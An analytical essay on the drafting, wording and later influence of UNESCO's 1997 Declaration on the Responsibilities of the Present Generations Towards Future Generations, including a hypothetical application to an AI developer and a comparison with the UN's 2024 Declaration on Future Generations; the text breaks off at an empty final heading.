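# UNESCO's 1997 Declaration on Responsibilities Towards Future Generations and its use as a precedent for existential-risk institutions

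## How the declaration was drafted, and why it speaks of responsibilities and not rights

On 12 November 1997, the last day of a three-week session in Paris, the member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*. It has a preamble and twelve articles, on subjects from the environment and the human genome to peace and education. Under Article 3, present generations should strive to keep humankind in existence.

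UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, adopted the declaration at its 29th session. The Executive Board, a smaller group of member states, prepares the Conference's decisions, and much of the argument over the text took place there. Unlike a UNESCO convention, which binds the states that ratify it, a declaration is neither ratified nor binding. UNESCO describes its declarations as principles and norms "intended to inspire the action of Member States".

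Lawyers call such texts soft law. Romeo Casabona, writing about genetics, defines soft law as norms that urge rather than compel, and describes how binding rules with sanctions have gradually replaced it in that field. Soft law can also contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. Duties to future generations have not become customary law, according to *Responsibilities of the Present Generation in Ensuring Peace and Security* by Ibrahim, an ambassador who took part in the first drafting meeting. Ibrahim accepts that many states have endorsed the principles but finds that future generations still have no legally enforceable rights.

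Since about 2020, scholars concerned with human extinction and advanced AI have cited texts of this kind as a precedent. Precedent here means an earlier text that shows states already accept an idea, not a court decision that binds later courts. These scholars' vocabulary includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The 1997 declaration predates both terms and grew out of ocean conservation and human rights law.

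### Cousteau's bill of rights

The campaign behind the declaration began with Jacques Cousteau, the French oceanographer and film-maker. Mac Farlane (1998), in *Los derechos humanos de las generaciones futuras*, credits him as the first to extend the idea of future generations beyond today's children to people not yet born. In 1975 Cousteau published an article called "A Bill of Rights for Future Generations". It ended with a draft declaration written at his initiative by three American academics. The draft went to the UN Secretary-General in the hope that the General Assembly would approve it. The Assembly did not, and the draft became a five-article petition that more than four million people signed.

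The dates are less certain than they may seem here. Saruwatari Zavala, in *Origen del concepto de generaciones futuras en el derecho internacional*, dates the writing of the text to 1975–1979, but cites Mac Farlane for this, so the two accounts are not independent. The Cousteau Society, which Cousteau founded, dates the launch of the campaign to the early 1990s. Both could be right if the text was written in the 1970s and the mass petition came later, but that is a guess.

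The bill's first article gives future generations "a right to an uncontaminated and undamaged Earth". Governments, non-governmental organisations and individuals were to secure it through educational, scientific and legislative measures. In his "Decalogue of the Sea", which Mac Farlane reprints, Cousteau wanted the living to leave enough resources for later generations to choose freely how to live, and he proposed a world ocean authority to write and update the rules. He later chaired a French Council for the Rights of Future Generations, attached to the environment ministry, and resigned over France's nuclear tests in the South Pacific in 1995.

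### The La Laguna declaration of 1994

UNESCO joined Cousteau's project as a partner in 1993. That November, its Director-General, Federico Mayor, initiated a meeting of experts, held at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife on 25 and 26 February 1994. Saruwatari Zavala counts 32 participants, including Cousteau and Mayor, while Mac Farlane counts 30, from about 20 countries. The participants, who were human rights lawyers, doctors, scientists and politicians, adopted a "Universal Declaration of the Human Rights of Future Generations" by consensus.

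The title deliberately echoed the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Nearly every one of the fourteen articles gives a right to "persons belonging to future generations". Some of these rights restate Cousteau's environmental concerns, but the list goes well beyond them. For instance, future people would have a right to know their origins and could not be held individually liable for their ancestors' crimes. Article 3 contains a right to life and to the continuation of humanity, and forbids acts that would irreversibly compromise the preservation of the human species. Article 13 describes future persons' exercise of all human rights as an inalienable right, valid against every source of power.

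The La Laguna text, however, provided little for enforcement. Article 14 left it to states to take legislative or other measures, with international cooperation, and created no new body. The text also had no legal standing of its own. Saruwatari Zavala points out that non-governmental experts cannot make an international norm, and she sees La Laguna's main contribution as the process it started.

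The name "La Laguna Declaration" can refer to three different texts. Before the 1994 declaration, the UN (1992) circulated a conference document of the same name, a general human rights text from a colloquium held in the same town on 1–4 November 1992. The UN covering note records that this colloquium also met under UNESCO's auspices with Mayor present, so the two are easy to confuse. Ibrahim also uses the name for the 1997 text, which differs from the 1994 one on the central point.

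### The Executive Board's doubts

Mayor put the experts' text before the Executive Board at its 145th session. The members were favourable enough to encourage him to show it to the UN Secretary-General and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. But Saruwatari Zavala reports that they also asked whether the rights were legal or moral, whether they were human rights or rights in some wider sense of international law, and whether they belonged to individuals or groups. These questions concerned what made the text distinctive, because on Mac Farlane's reading the La Laguna experts had meant human rights in the full sense, which the law should protect and which each future person would hold as a particular individual.

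In the worldwide consultation that followed, some experts suggested that the General Conference adopt a declaration on the rights of future generations, as a contribution to the fiftieth anniversaries of the UN and UNESCO. Work on a new draft included examining whether the law could protect people who did not yet exist. At this point Héctor Gros Espiell, a Uruguayan jurist, gave Mayor an alternative text, "Future Generations and Human Rights", which focused on the responsibilities of the living.

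By its 147th session, in 1995, the Board had both approaches before it. Document 147 EX/16 annexed two draft declarations, one on the rights of future generations and one on future generations and human rights. The second has the same title as Gros Espiell's text. The debate ended in favour of an instrument on the responsibilities and obligations of present generations. Some members asked to replace "rights of future generations" with "interests and needs of future generations", because other international instruments already referred to interests and benefits. Another suggestion was to make the text a declaration rather than a binding instrument, since it would then have moral and ethical force.

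Those members justified the new wording as consistent with existing texts. That reason does not imply that future people cannot have rights, and Saruwatari Zavala mentions no vote on the question. The Board chose language that its members could support without settling it.

### Can people who do not exist hold rights?

In ordinary legal thinking, a right belongs to someone who can claim it, waive it or go to court over it. A person who will be born in 2300 can do none of these things today, and nobody knows who that person will be. Ferrer Ortega and Ferrer Ortega, in *El problema de la fundamentación filosófica de los derechos de las generaciones*, add that the future community might never be born, since nothing guarantees that the human race will continue. Among the sceptics, they single out the economist Wilfred Beckerman, who denies that future generations can have rights. They also see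 a practical difficulty, because even if such rights exist, someone would have to design a system of justice to watch over them and punish breaches.

Mac Farlane defends the La Laguna approach by analogy with the unborn. Roman law took account of children already conceived, the law of inheritance still does, and the Chilean constitution protects the life of those about to be born. The analogy is weaker than he supposes, because a child in the womb already exists and has identifiable parents, whereas most members of future generations have not been conceived, and many never will be if people today choose differently. He argues more persuasively that the rights of future people create matching duties for the living, so the rights have an effect before anyone exists to hold them. But the duties are what people today would have to comply with, so it is fair to ask what the rights add. One answer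 is that a right is harder to trade away for present convenience than an interest is, and the La Laguna experts wrote Article 13 to prevent such trades.

As Ferrer Ortega and Ferrer Ortega summarise her position, Edith Brown Weiss, an American lawyer and an early writer on the subject, argues instead that an obligation can exist without a definite person on the other side of it. In her view, the rights belong to generations, not individuals, and are unlike ownership of a thing or a debt to a bank. *Reply to Barresi* (1997) contains a similar argument, that future generations should have rights as a class and that a theory built only on individual rights may suit Western legal thought but not African or Eastern thought.

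If the holder of the rights is a class, no one needs to know who its members will be. This would not have solved the problem for the La Laguna text, which gave the rights to persons rather than to a class.

Extinction makes the problem worse. If humanity died out, the right to humanity's continuation in Article 3 of the La Laguna text would have no holder, because the people whose right had been violated would never exist. The living can fail in a responsibility, however, even if no one comes after them. Nothing in Saruwatari Zavala's account suggests that Board members were thinking of this, but their change of wording made a provision on human survival easier to defend. The drawback is that nobody is in a position to complain when the living neglect such a responsibility.

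Robles Garza, in *Los derechos de las futuras generaciones*, reads the adopted declaration as partly settling who holds rights, at least on the free choice of political, economic and social systems. The drafting history is evidence against her reading, because freedom of choice was a right of future generations in the 1994 text but became something present generations should make every effort to ensure in the 1997 text.

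### The Taormina draft and the missing body

Mayor had a new version ready for the General Conference's 28th session, which received it for information only. Document 28 C/INF.20, dated 4 November 1995, was a preliminary draft on "the responsibilities of the present generations towards future generations" and already had the final declaration's title. The Board wanted the list of responsibilities to include equity and solidarity with the least protected groups alive today. UNESCO's programme for 1996–1997 then provided for an international consultation on the possibility of drafting a declaration, which suggests that member states had not yet committed to one.

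High-level experts met at Taormina, in Sicily, on 19 and 20 June 1996 and revised the 1995 document line by line. They produced a preamble and thirteen articles under a new title, "The Protection of Future Generations". They emphasized solving present problems so that the burden of the past would not compromise the needs and interests of future generations. Article 1 addressed future generations' freedom of choice.

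On 16 January 1997 Mayor sent this draft to member states for comment. By 4 April fifteen had replied, including China, Cuba, Finland, the Philippines, Poland and Russia. All fifteen agreed that UNESCO should adopt such an instrument, but UNESCO had more than 180 members, and no large Western state was among the fifteen. The replies included proposals for articles on future generations' fundamental right to education and on access to information technology. The adopted text has no article on information technology, and its paragraph on education presents education as a means to peace and tolerance, not as a right.

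Saruwatari Zavala reports two reservations, one of them about the term "future generations" in Article 1. The General Conference kept the term without defining it, but a 2024 draft of the UN's own declaration defined future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist".

The other reservation concerned Article 13, paragraph 3(ii), which provided for creating a body to make application of the declaration more effective. This is the closest the drafting came to an institution, and very little is known about it. Saruwatari Zavala paraphrases the clause in a few words and does not name the states that had reservations. Her description would fit a committee of experts reviewing government reports, an independent guardian for future people, or a small office inside UNESCO. It does not specify what powers the body would have had, who would have funded it, or whether the clause would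 have created it outright or only allowed it to be created later. The idea was probably a late addition, since the La Laguna text of 1994 had nothing like it.

The adopted declaration has twelve articles, none of which creates such a body. Article 12, on implementation, leaves it to states, international organisations, individuals and others to promote the declaration's ideals, and to UNESCO to publicise them.

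It has not been established why the clause was deleted. Governments may have struck it out because they objected to it, but the only evidence is that some states had expressed reservations by April and the clause was gone by November. A reservation was not enough by itself to remove something from the draft, since states expressed reservations about the term "future generations" in the same round of replies and that term ended up in the title. Cost could also explain the deletion, as could unease about attaching a supervisory organ to a text meant to have only moral force.

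## What the text asks of the living, and what it leaves out

In the preamble to the adopted declaration, UNESCO's member states describe themselves as conscious that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened", but they name no cause. The La Laguna experts had been blunter in 1994. In their preamble, which Mac Farlane reprints, they blamed earlier generations for the threat to humanity's perpetuation and singled out rich countries' waste of non-renewable resources. The 1997 preamble lists present-day problems to solve for the sake of both the living and the unborn, including poverty, unemployment, threats to the environment and "technological and material underdevelopment". The concern there is that people lack technology, whereas Articles 4 and 6 address the harm it might cause.

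Article 1 sets out a general duty to safeguard the needs and interests of present and future generations, and Article 2 covers their freedom to choose political, economic and social systems. Articles 3 to 6 cover humankind, the Earth, the environment and the human genome. Articles 7 and 8 cover culture and the common heritage of humankind, a legal category for things like the deep seabed that belong to no single state. Articles 9 to 11 cover peace, development and education, and discrimination, and Article 12 covers implementation.

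The twelve articles of 1997 do not mention weapons of mass destruction or the climate, although the preamble cites the 1992 climate convention. The La Laguna text mentioned both, the weapons in its article on peace and the climate in its article on the environment. The only dangers that the 1997 articles connect with humankind's existence are pollution, in Article 5(2), and scientific and technological progress, in Article 6.

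### The articles that bear on survival

Under Article 3, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with respect for human dignity. No other article is mainly about the continuation of the human race. The dignity condition would stop a government from using the article to justify forcing people to have children. The article sets no time horizon or minimum population, so a few thousand survivors of a catastrophe would still count as humankind.

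Article 4 gives present generations the responsibility to hand on an Earth that human activity will not "one day" irreversibly damage. Taken literally, this covers damage people do in 2300, which nobody alive today can rule out. It also protects the planet, not specifically the people on it. A disease that killed every human but left the forests and oceans intact would hardly count as damage to the Earth. The article's second sentence comes closer to covering human extinction. Each generation should take care that scientific and technological progress "in all fields" does not harm life on Earth, which includes human life.

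Under Article 5(4), present generations should take into account the possible consequences of major projects for future generations before carrying them out. It is the only provision that sets out a step to take before acting. The step resembles an environmental impact assessment, which *Anticipatory duties under the human right to science and international biomedical law* (2023) describes as a well-established obligation in environmental law where an activity risks significant harm. But Article 5(4) is much looser, because nobody has to investigate the consequences, publish them or change the plan. The earlier La Laguna text had obliged states to determine the consequences of major projects, but the 1997 provision mentions neither states nor a duty to determine consequences.

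Article 5 is headed "Protection of the environment". The wording of paragraph 4 does not limit it to environmental effects, but its La Laguna forerunner was also in an article on the environment, in the same sentence as a duty to watch over environmental quality. The drafters probably had dams and power stations in mind.

Article 6 has a similar problem. Its second sentence is broad: progress in science and technology "should not in any way impair or compromise" the survival of human beings or of other species. (Saruwatari Zavala points out that the other species were an addition to the La Laguna text, which protected only the human one.) But the article's heading is "Human genome and biodiversity", and *Anticipatory duties* treats the sentence as a duty in the field of human genetics. The wording could also apply to nuclear physics or computing, though the heading suggests that it covers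 only biology.

### How firm the duties are

The verbs vary a good deal in strength. The table runs from the firmest to the weakest.

| Wording | Where | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "must" | Article 3, second sentence; Article 6, first sentence | the "nature and form of human life"; the human genome and biodiversity |
| "have the responsibility" | Articles 1, 4 and 7 | everyone's needs and interests; an Earth without irreversible damage; cultural heritage |
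| "should ensure", "should preserve", "should spare", "should refrain", "should not" | Articles 5(2), 5(3), 6 (second sentence), 9, 10(1) and 11 | pollution; natural resources; survival of species; peace and war; development; discrimination |
| "should take care", "should take into account" | Article 4, second sentence; Article 7, first sentence; Article 5(4) | effects of technology on life; cultural diversity; major projects |
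| "should strive", "make every effort" | Article 3, first sentence; Article 5(1); Article 2 | perpetuation of humankind; sustainable development; freedom of choice |

Article 8 is a permission, so it does not fit the scale. Present generations may use the common heritage if they do not irreversibly compromise it.

The Declaration uses its strongest wording for the things it defines least clearly. Its two "must" sentences are about protecting the human genome and the form of human life, but both are in the passive, so they assign the task to nobody. Article 1 makes present generations responsible for "fully" safeguarding the needs and interests of present and future people. This is impossible whenever those interests conflict, and the article has no rule for choosing between them.

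By contrast, present generations should only "strive" to ensure the continuation of humankind, so a generation could try, fail and still have complied. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result, and *Anticipatory duties* places duties about future harm in this class generally. That is reasonable for survival, which nobody can guarantee. But an obligation of conduct needs some standard of effort, and Article 3 doesn't set one.

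Translation does not explain the Declaration's weak wording, since the first sentence of Article 3 (*devraient s'efforcer*) and Article 5(4) are just as soft in French. The French version, UNESCO's *Déclaration sur les responsabilités des générations présentes envers les générations futures* (1997), is firmer in other places. Where the English of Articles 4 and 7 has "should take care", the French has the future tense (*veillera*, *veilleront*), which French legal drafters use for obligations.

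Colunga Lozano, in *Global Governance for Future Generations*, compared the declaration with four UN declarations from 1972 to 2020 and found that it was the only one that never uses the word "prevent". She calls its language proactive rather than preventive, with verbs such as "bequeath" and "preserve". This reading puts too much weight on one word, because the declaration's calls to spare future generations war and pollution are calls for prevention. Her own coding also found ten passages on disaster prevention in the declaration, more than in any of the other four.

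None of these verbs is legally binding, so they mainly show how firmly governments were willing to speak. The same governments had used firmer language a day earlier in UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), which is also non-binding. The General Conference adopted it on 11 November 1997, according to *Global Bioethics*. Under Article 11, practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted". Article 5 allows research that affects a person's genome only after a rigorous assessment of the risks and benefits. Both provisions cover identifiable acts, whereas the "must" adopted the next day concerns the nature and form of human life.

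### Treating future people well, and having any

Most of the articles are based on the assumption that people will live after us, and they concern how we should treat those people. Future generations should inherit natural resources, languages, monuments and peace, and they should not suffer discrimination.

If the last human beings died in 2150, nobody afterwards would breathe dirty air or find a museum empty, so nobody would be worse off because earlier generations had failed to look after the air or the museum. Extinction would therefore not breach a duty to treat future people well, but it would breach a duty to see that humankind continues. The Declaration includes this second duty in the first sentence of Article 3 and the second sentence of Article 6, and its preamble refers to solidarity between generations "for the perpetuation of humankind".

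Article 1 probably can't create a duty to continue humankind by counting existence among the interests of future generations, because an interest needs someone to have it. The drafters met the same difficulty with rights. But Article 1 also protects present generations, so it covers a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ended the human race, since either would kill billions of people already alive. The duty to continue humankind therefore matters most where no living person suffers, for instance if birth rates fell by free choice until nobody was left. In a violent extinction, it adds the absence of future people to the deaths as a second reason for concern.

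Colunga Lozano argues that the declaration's solidarity aims at the wellbeing of the species rather than of individual future people, and that this brings it closer to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. She relies on the preamble's phrase about perpetuation, which supports her, and on Article 11, which does not, since only individuals who exist can suffer discrimination. The link with utilitarianism is also doubtful, because utilitarians care about a species for the happiness of its members, and Article 3 does not mention happiness.

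Article 3 is narrower than the idea of existential risk, which covers more than extinction. A permanent world dictatorship would satisfy the first sentence of Article 3, because humankind would continue. Article 2, on the free choice of political systems, would be the relevant provision.

### The "nature and form of human life"

The second sentence of Article 3 begins with "Consequently", which presents it as following from the duty to perpetuate humankind with dignity. The Declaration does not explain what would undermine the nature or form of human life. The best guide is the La Laguna text, whose Article 3 forbade harm to "the human form of life" and gave examples: acts that irreversibly endanger the survival of the species or the human genome and genetic heritage, and acts that tend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The last example closely follows the legal definition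 of genocide. Saruwatari Zavala reads the 1997 sentence similarly and gives the example of genetic manipulation that attacks or destroys an ethnic or racial group.

The 1997 text gives no examples, only the words "in any way whatsoever". On a wide reading, they would forbid every heritable change to the human genome, including one that removed a fatal disease. Governments probably did not mean this. In its genome declaration, adopted the day before, UNESCO said only that germ-line interventions "could be" contrary to human dignity, and left a committee to advise on them. *Anticipatory duties* also rejects the view that human rights law automatically makes germ-line editing illegal.

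A wide reading would also make Article 3 contradict itself. If people one day needed an inherited resistance to some disease to survive, the first sentence would favour giving it to them and the second would forbid it. The second sentence has the stronger verb, so the prohibition would prevail.

### Article 12 and the missing machinery

Articles 1 to 11 mostly address "the present generations", which means everybody alive. *Anticipatory duties* argues that this group is too abstract to bear duties under international law or to be held to account. It proposes treating concern for future generations as a duty of states to act with precaution and due diligence. That is a sensible use of the idea, but it is not in the 1997 text.

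Article 12 names specific actors: states, the UN system, other intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations, individuals, and public and private bodies. They should promote respect for the declaration's ideals, "in particular through education, training and information", and encourage the recognition and application of those ideals by all appropriate means. Promoting respect for an ideal is different from carrying it out, so a ministry could do much of what Article 12 requires by printing the text in school books, whatever its policy on nuclear weapons.

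Unlike the earlier La Laguna text, Article 12 does not call for legislation. Ibrahim nevertheless cites it in urging parliaments to write the principles into national law. The phrase "all appropriate means" could include legislation, but a parliament that did nothing would not clearly be in breach.

Under the article's second paragraph, UNESCO is to distribute the text as widely as possible and raise public awareness of its ideals. States do not have to report on what they have done. The declaration contains no complaints procedure, budget or review date, and it omits the supervising body that was in the Taormina draft.

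UNESCO could have put stronger follow-up provisions in Article 12 without turning the declaration into a binding convention. The genome declaration gives UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee the job of advising on follow-up. The resolution adopted with UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) goes further. It asks states to notify the Director-General regularly of the steps they take, and the Director-General to report back to the General Conference.

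### An example: a company releases an AI model

None of the articles mentions artificial intelligence. The application below is the author's interpretation and isn't based on official commentary. Suppose a company decides to train an AI model that could do scientific research with little supervision, and to sell access to it around the world.

Article 5(4) would apply first. It is addressed to present generations, which includes the company's directors but equally their customers and everyone else. If training the model is a "major project", the directors should consider the consequences for future generations before training starts, not just before release. A short memo that they read and then ignored might be enough, and only they would check it. Because Article 5 is headed "Protection of the environment", they could also argue that the paragraph covers their data centres' electricity and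 water use but not what the model might do.

Article 4 applies more clearly, since "in all fields" includes computing. As part of the present generation, the company should take care that the model does not harm life on Earth, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. The article does not specify how much care is enough, and it gives no one the power to decide this or to inspect the company's tests.

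On the broad reading of Article 6, progress in AI should not compromise the preservation of the human species. The grammatical subject is "progress", so an AI company would have to infer that it is among those responsible. It would also have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is enough to "compromise" survival, and no outside body would review its decision.

Under Article 3, the company should strive to keep humankind in existence. It could cite its safety work as an example of striving, and could even argue that releasing the model counts because the model might help find vaccines. A critic could reply that delay would be safer, but Article 3 contains no test for settling the disagreement and gives no one the authority to settle it.

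Only Article 12 expressly covers companies, such as AI developers, as "private bodies". Under it, they should promote the declaration's ideals, which they could do with a staff course or a public statement. UNESCO's task is to publicise those ideals, not to inspect companies. A government could pass a law requiring an independent risk assessment before an AI model is trained and cite Article 5(4) as a reason for it, but inspectors would then be enforcing national law rather than the declaration.

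## What became of the declaration after 1997

Jacques Cousteau died in June 1997, a few months before UNESCO's General Conference adopted the declaration. In October 2001 the Cousteau Society was still petitioning the UN for a bill of rights for future generations. It had some reason to continue, since the declaration gave future people no rights and came from a single UN agency, whereas Cousteau had wanted one from the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

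Officials have cited the declaration in a number of documents since 1997. Often it is one of many texts listed in a long preamble, and the new document would have been the same without it. A citation is evidence of influence only if the drafters also took something from the declaration, such as a principle or a task.

### UNESCO's own later texts

UNESCO's member states cited the declaration in October 2005, when they adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights. The preamble lists fifteen instruments that UNESCO "notes", and the future-generations declaration is the tenth. Being listed there does not imply low status, since the list also includes the two main human rights treaties of 1966. But in a later clause, the drafters describe themselves as "drawing on the principles already stated in" only two earlier texts, the 1997 genome declaration and a 2003 declaration on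 human genetic data.

That clause also mentions the responsibility of present generations towards future ones, in nearly the same words as the 1997 title. Under Article 16 of the 2005 declaration, decision-makers should give "due regard" to the impact of the life sciences on future generations, including on their genes. Article 6 of the 1997 declaration addresses a similar subject but uses "must". The 2005 declaration lists the future-generations declaration and perhaps echoes it slightly, but the idea could equally have come from the genome declaration.

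The 1997 declaration played a larger role in UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change*, which the General Conference adopted in 2017. The preamble cites the 1997 declaration in its first clause, before the Rio Declaration and the Paris Agreement. Article 11 recommends teaching people about "present generations' responsibilities to future generations", which applies to climate change the kind of educational work that Article 12 of the 1997 declaration called for.

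The firmer parts of the 2017 text come from other sources. Its rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures closely follows the Rio Declaration of 1992, and the 1997 text has no such rule. Article 6 of the 2017 text says that states should take into account, among other things, the survival of future generations, because it depends on how people use resources today, but this is narrower than a duty to keep humankind in existence.

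UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) has a less certain connection to the 1997 declaration. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) lists it, in an annex, among instruments that refer to future generations. But the list also includes the UN Charter and a 1946 whaling convention, so inclusion does not show that the 1997 declaration influenced a text.

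### The genome declaration's advantages

The genome declaration that the General Conference had adopted a day earlier was no more binding, but it had stronger support. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee backed it, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1998.

The committee's effect is easier to see. Two more declarations in the same field followed, on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in 2005. In the resolution adopting the 2005 declaration, UNESCO asked the International Bioethics Committee and a parallel committee of governments to help promote it. Members of a standing committee have professional reasons to return to a subject and are well placed to propose the next declaration, but the future-generations declaration gave nobody that role.

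The nearest equivalent to a monitoring body for the 1997 declaration appeared only in 2017. UNESCO's climate declaration of that year credits the work of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, one of UNESCO's expert bodies, and names it as a partner in promoting the climate declaration's principles. The commission's task there concerns climate ethics and does not include checking what states have done about the twelve articles of 1997.

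Part of the genome declaration's success must be due to its subject. Hospitals and laboratories had an immediate use for rules on genetics, and a text on bioethics would naturally draw on one about the genome. In the 2017 declaration, where the future-generations text was the better fit, UNESCO put it first in the preamble and left the genome declaration out. Subject matter explains less well why bioethics got a series of declarations and a committee to look after them, while future generations did not.

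It is harder to tell how much the General Assembly's endorsement of the genome declaration mattered. In the 2005 preamble, UNESCO recalls that declaration as a General Conference text and does not mention the Assembly. If the endorsement mattered, it was probably in New York, where diplomats start from the UN's own resolutions. Guterres's 2023 brief, which surveys earlier commitments to future generations, mentions UNESCO's adoption of the future-generations declaration but no endorsement by the Assembly.

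### From one sentence to a source of articles

At a UN conference on sustainable development in 2012, governments asked for a report on the needs of future generations. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, responded with *Intergenerational Solidarity and the Needs of Future Generations* (2013). The report's survey of legal instruments has one sentence on the 1997 declaration, stating that it "directly addresses the issue".

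Ban's 2013 survey included the 1997 declaration among several dozen pieces of evidence. He concluded from the survey that states had already made some international commitments for the sake of future generations. He also found that most of the references to future generations were in preambles, and that no binding instrument specifically committed states to protecting future people. Unlike most of the texts, the 1997 declaration addresses future generations in its operative articles, but these are not binding.

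Ten years later, UN Secretary-General Guterres made much fuller use of the declaration. In his policy brief, he called it "the first international declaration on the issue" and suggested basing parts of a new UN declaration on its articles. Articles 1 and 2 would support recognising future generations' needs, interests and freedom of choice, and Articles 3, 4 and 5 would support a commitment to "the continued existence of humanity and preservation of the human species".

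Guterres used particular articles of the declaration as material for a new text. His version of Article 3 would have been firmer than the original, under which present generations need only "strive". He did not list Article 6, although it contains an explicit sentence on the survival of the human species, possibly because its heading is about the genome and biodiversity.

In May 2023 the heads of the UN's agencies and programmes endorsed eight principles to guide their own organisations. The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023) cites in its preamble a long history on which these build, including "in particular" the 1997 declaration and Ban's report. A UNESCO representative helped draft the document, which may help explain why it mentions the declaration.

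The eight principles owe less to the 1997 text than the preamble suggests. None is a commitment to keep humankind in existence, and only the third mentions human survival, as something threatened by climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution. Under the fourth principle, the UN system should exercise due diligence, take precautions under uncertainty and promote "rigorous future impact assessments". This goes beyond anything in the 1997 text, and well beyond Article 5(4). Each organisation applies the principles as its own mandate and rules allow.

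### Rights return, and drop out again

The fifth of the Common Principles describes future generations as "rights holders". UNESCO's Executive Board had avoided describing them this way in 1995, choosing to speak of the responsibilities of the living instead.

A group of experts had reached the same position three months before the UN officials. They adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations in February 2023, after six years of research and consultation, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*. The principles treat future generations as holders of internationally recognised human rights but, like the La Laguna text of 1994, have no legal standing of their own.

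Sandra Liebenberg, who chaired the drafting committee, told Eco-Business that nobody can draw a neat line between present and future generations, and that if recognition waits, it may come too late to repair the harm. Her second point is a good reason to act before future people are born. But the argument supports early protection more clearly than it supports rights, because a responsibility of the living also applies before those people are born. It also doesn't resolve the difficulty that extinction posed for the La Laguna text.

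UN officials kept using the older vocabulary. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024) explained that people commonly express duties to the future as responsibilities and obligations of the present.

Governments returned to the question of rights for future generations when they negotiated their own declaration for the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting in New York in September 2024. Diplomats from Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations. Their first version, the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), circulated in March and used the word "rights" for future generations in three places. Negotiators had removed all three by September. A guarantee of the "rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity" became an "opportunity" to thrive. A promise to guarantee future generations' rights to health became a promise to protect the right to health,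 for the well-being of present and future generations. Negotiators also cut "rights" from the phrase "needs, interests and rights".

The remaining text referred to "needs and interests", the wording of Article 1 of the 1997 declaration, which is close to what some Executive Board members had asked for in 1995. Governments had now twice received a draft that included rights for future generations and adopted a text without them. Neither occasion proves that states reject such rights, but together the two make it hard to cite intergovernmental texts in support of those rights.

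### The texts of 1997 and 2024 compared

The UN General Assembly adopted the final *Declaration on Future Generations* without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to *The Pact for the Future*. The 2024 declaration is longer than the 1997 one and covers much that the earlier text did not, including migration, health care and disability.

| | 1997 declaration | 2024 declaration |
|---|---|---|
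| Who undertakes the duties | Mostly "the present generations" | Heads of state and government |
| Survival of humankind | Present generations "should strive to ensure" it (Article 3) | No commitment |
| Technology | Progress "should not in any way impair or compromise" human survival (Article 6) | States will use the benefits and "mitigate the associated risks" (paragraph 19) |
| Looking ahead | Take the consequences of major projects into account beforehand (Article 5(4)) | Promote impact assessments and develop stronger risk analysis (paragraph 26) |
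| Follow-up | Promotion by UNESCO and others; no review (Article 12) | A report by the Secretary-General and a General Assembly meeting in the 2028–2029 session (paragraph 32) |

The 2024 text is weaker on human survival than the 1997 declaration. It defines future generations as those "who will inherit this planet", which assumes there will be some. Paragraph 20 mentions declining birth rates, but only as a matter for cooperation between states, alongside rapid population growth and ageing. In paragraph 27, states promise to prepare for "global shocks", a term that could cover a catastrophe that ends humanity but applies equally to a financial crisis.

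Guterres's proposed commitment to the continued existence of humanity had disappeared by March 2024. The United Nations zero draft does not contain it, so no government had to strike it out of that draft. The omission is evidence of low priority more than of open opposition, and the Pact addresses some of the dangers elsewhere. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025) describes the Pact's disarmament commitments on nuclear, biological, chemical and lethal autonomous weapons.

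The two texts also treat technology differently. Article 6 of the 1997 text describes a result that scientific progress should never have, however large its benefits. Paragraph 19 of the 2024 text pairs benefits with risks and calls for "effective, inclusive and equitable governance", but it names no unacceptable risk. Much of the paragraph is about closing digital divides and transferring technology to developing countries. The 2024 text is more practical in one respect, since it makes governance the job of states, but the 1997 text would give critics of a dangerous research programme a clearer standard.

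The newer declaration has stronger follow-up provisions than the 1997 one, although negotiators weakened them. The zero draft had offered several options, including an annual forum or high-level meeting, a permanent item on the General Assembly's agenda and a yearly report. States agreed to only one meeting and one report. The draft would also have encouraged the Secretary-General to appoint an envoy for future generations, but in the final text states only "take note" of the proposal. Even so, governments now know roughly when they will be asked what they have done, whereas Article 12 of the 1997 declaration set no date for this.

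The 2024 declaration does not mention the 1997 one. The only texts its preamble recalls by name came from the UN or a UN conference: the Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Rio Declaration, the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development and a political declaration from 2023. An endorsement like the one the genome declaration received in 1998 could have helped the 1997 declaration here. The UN also had many other texts it could cite, since at least 394 General Assembly resolutions had referred to future generations by January 2023.

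The omission has affected how people tell the history. On the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a web page that tracks the proposed envoy, UN staff describe the needs and interests of future generations as a goal "enshrined for the first time in international agreements" in 2024. Tilbury (2026) makes a similar claim in *Future Generations in Global Governance*. The claim is wrong on any ordinary reading, because UNESCO's member states had already agreed in Article 1 of the 1997 declaration that those needs and interests should be safeguarded. It would be defensible if it referred only to the first General Assembly declaration wholly about future generations. Guterres had given the correct chronology in his brief eighteen months before the summit.

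### Carrying out the 2024 declaration

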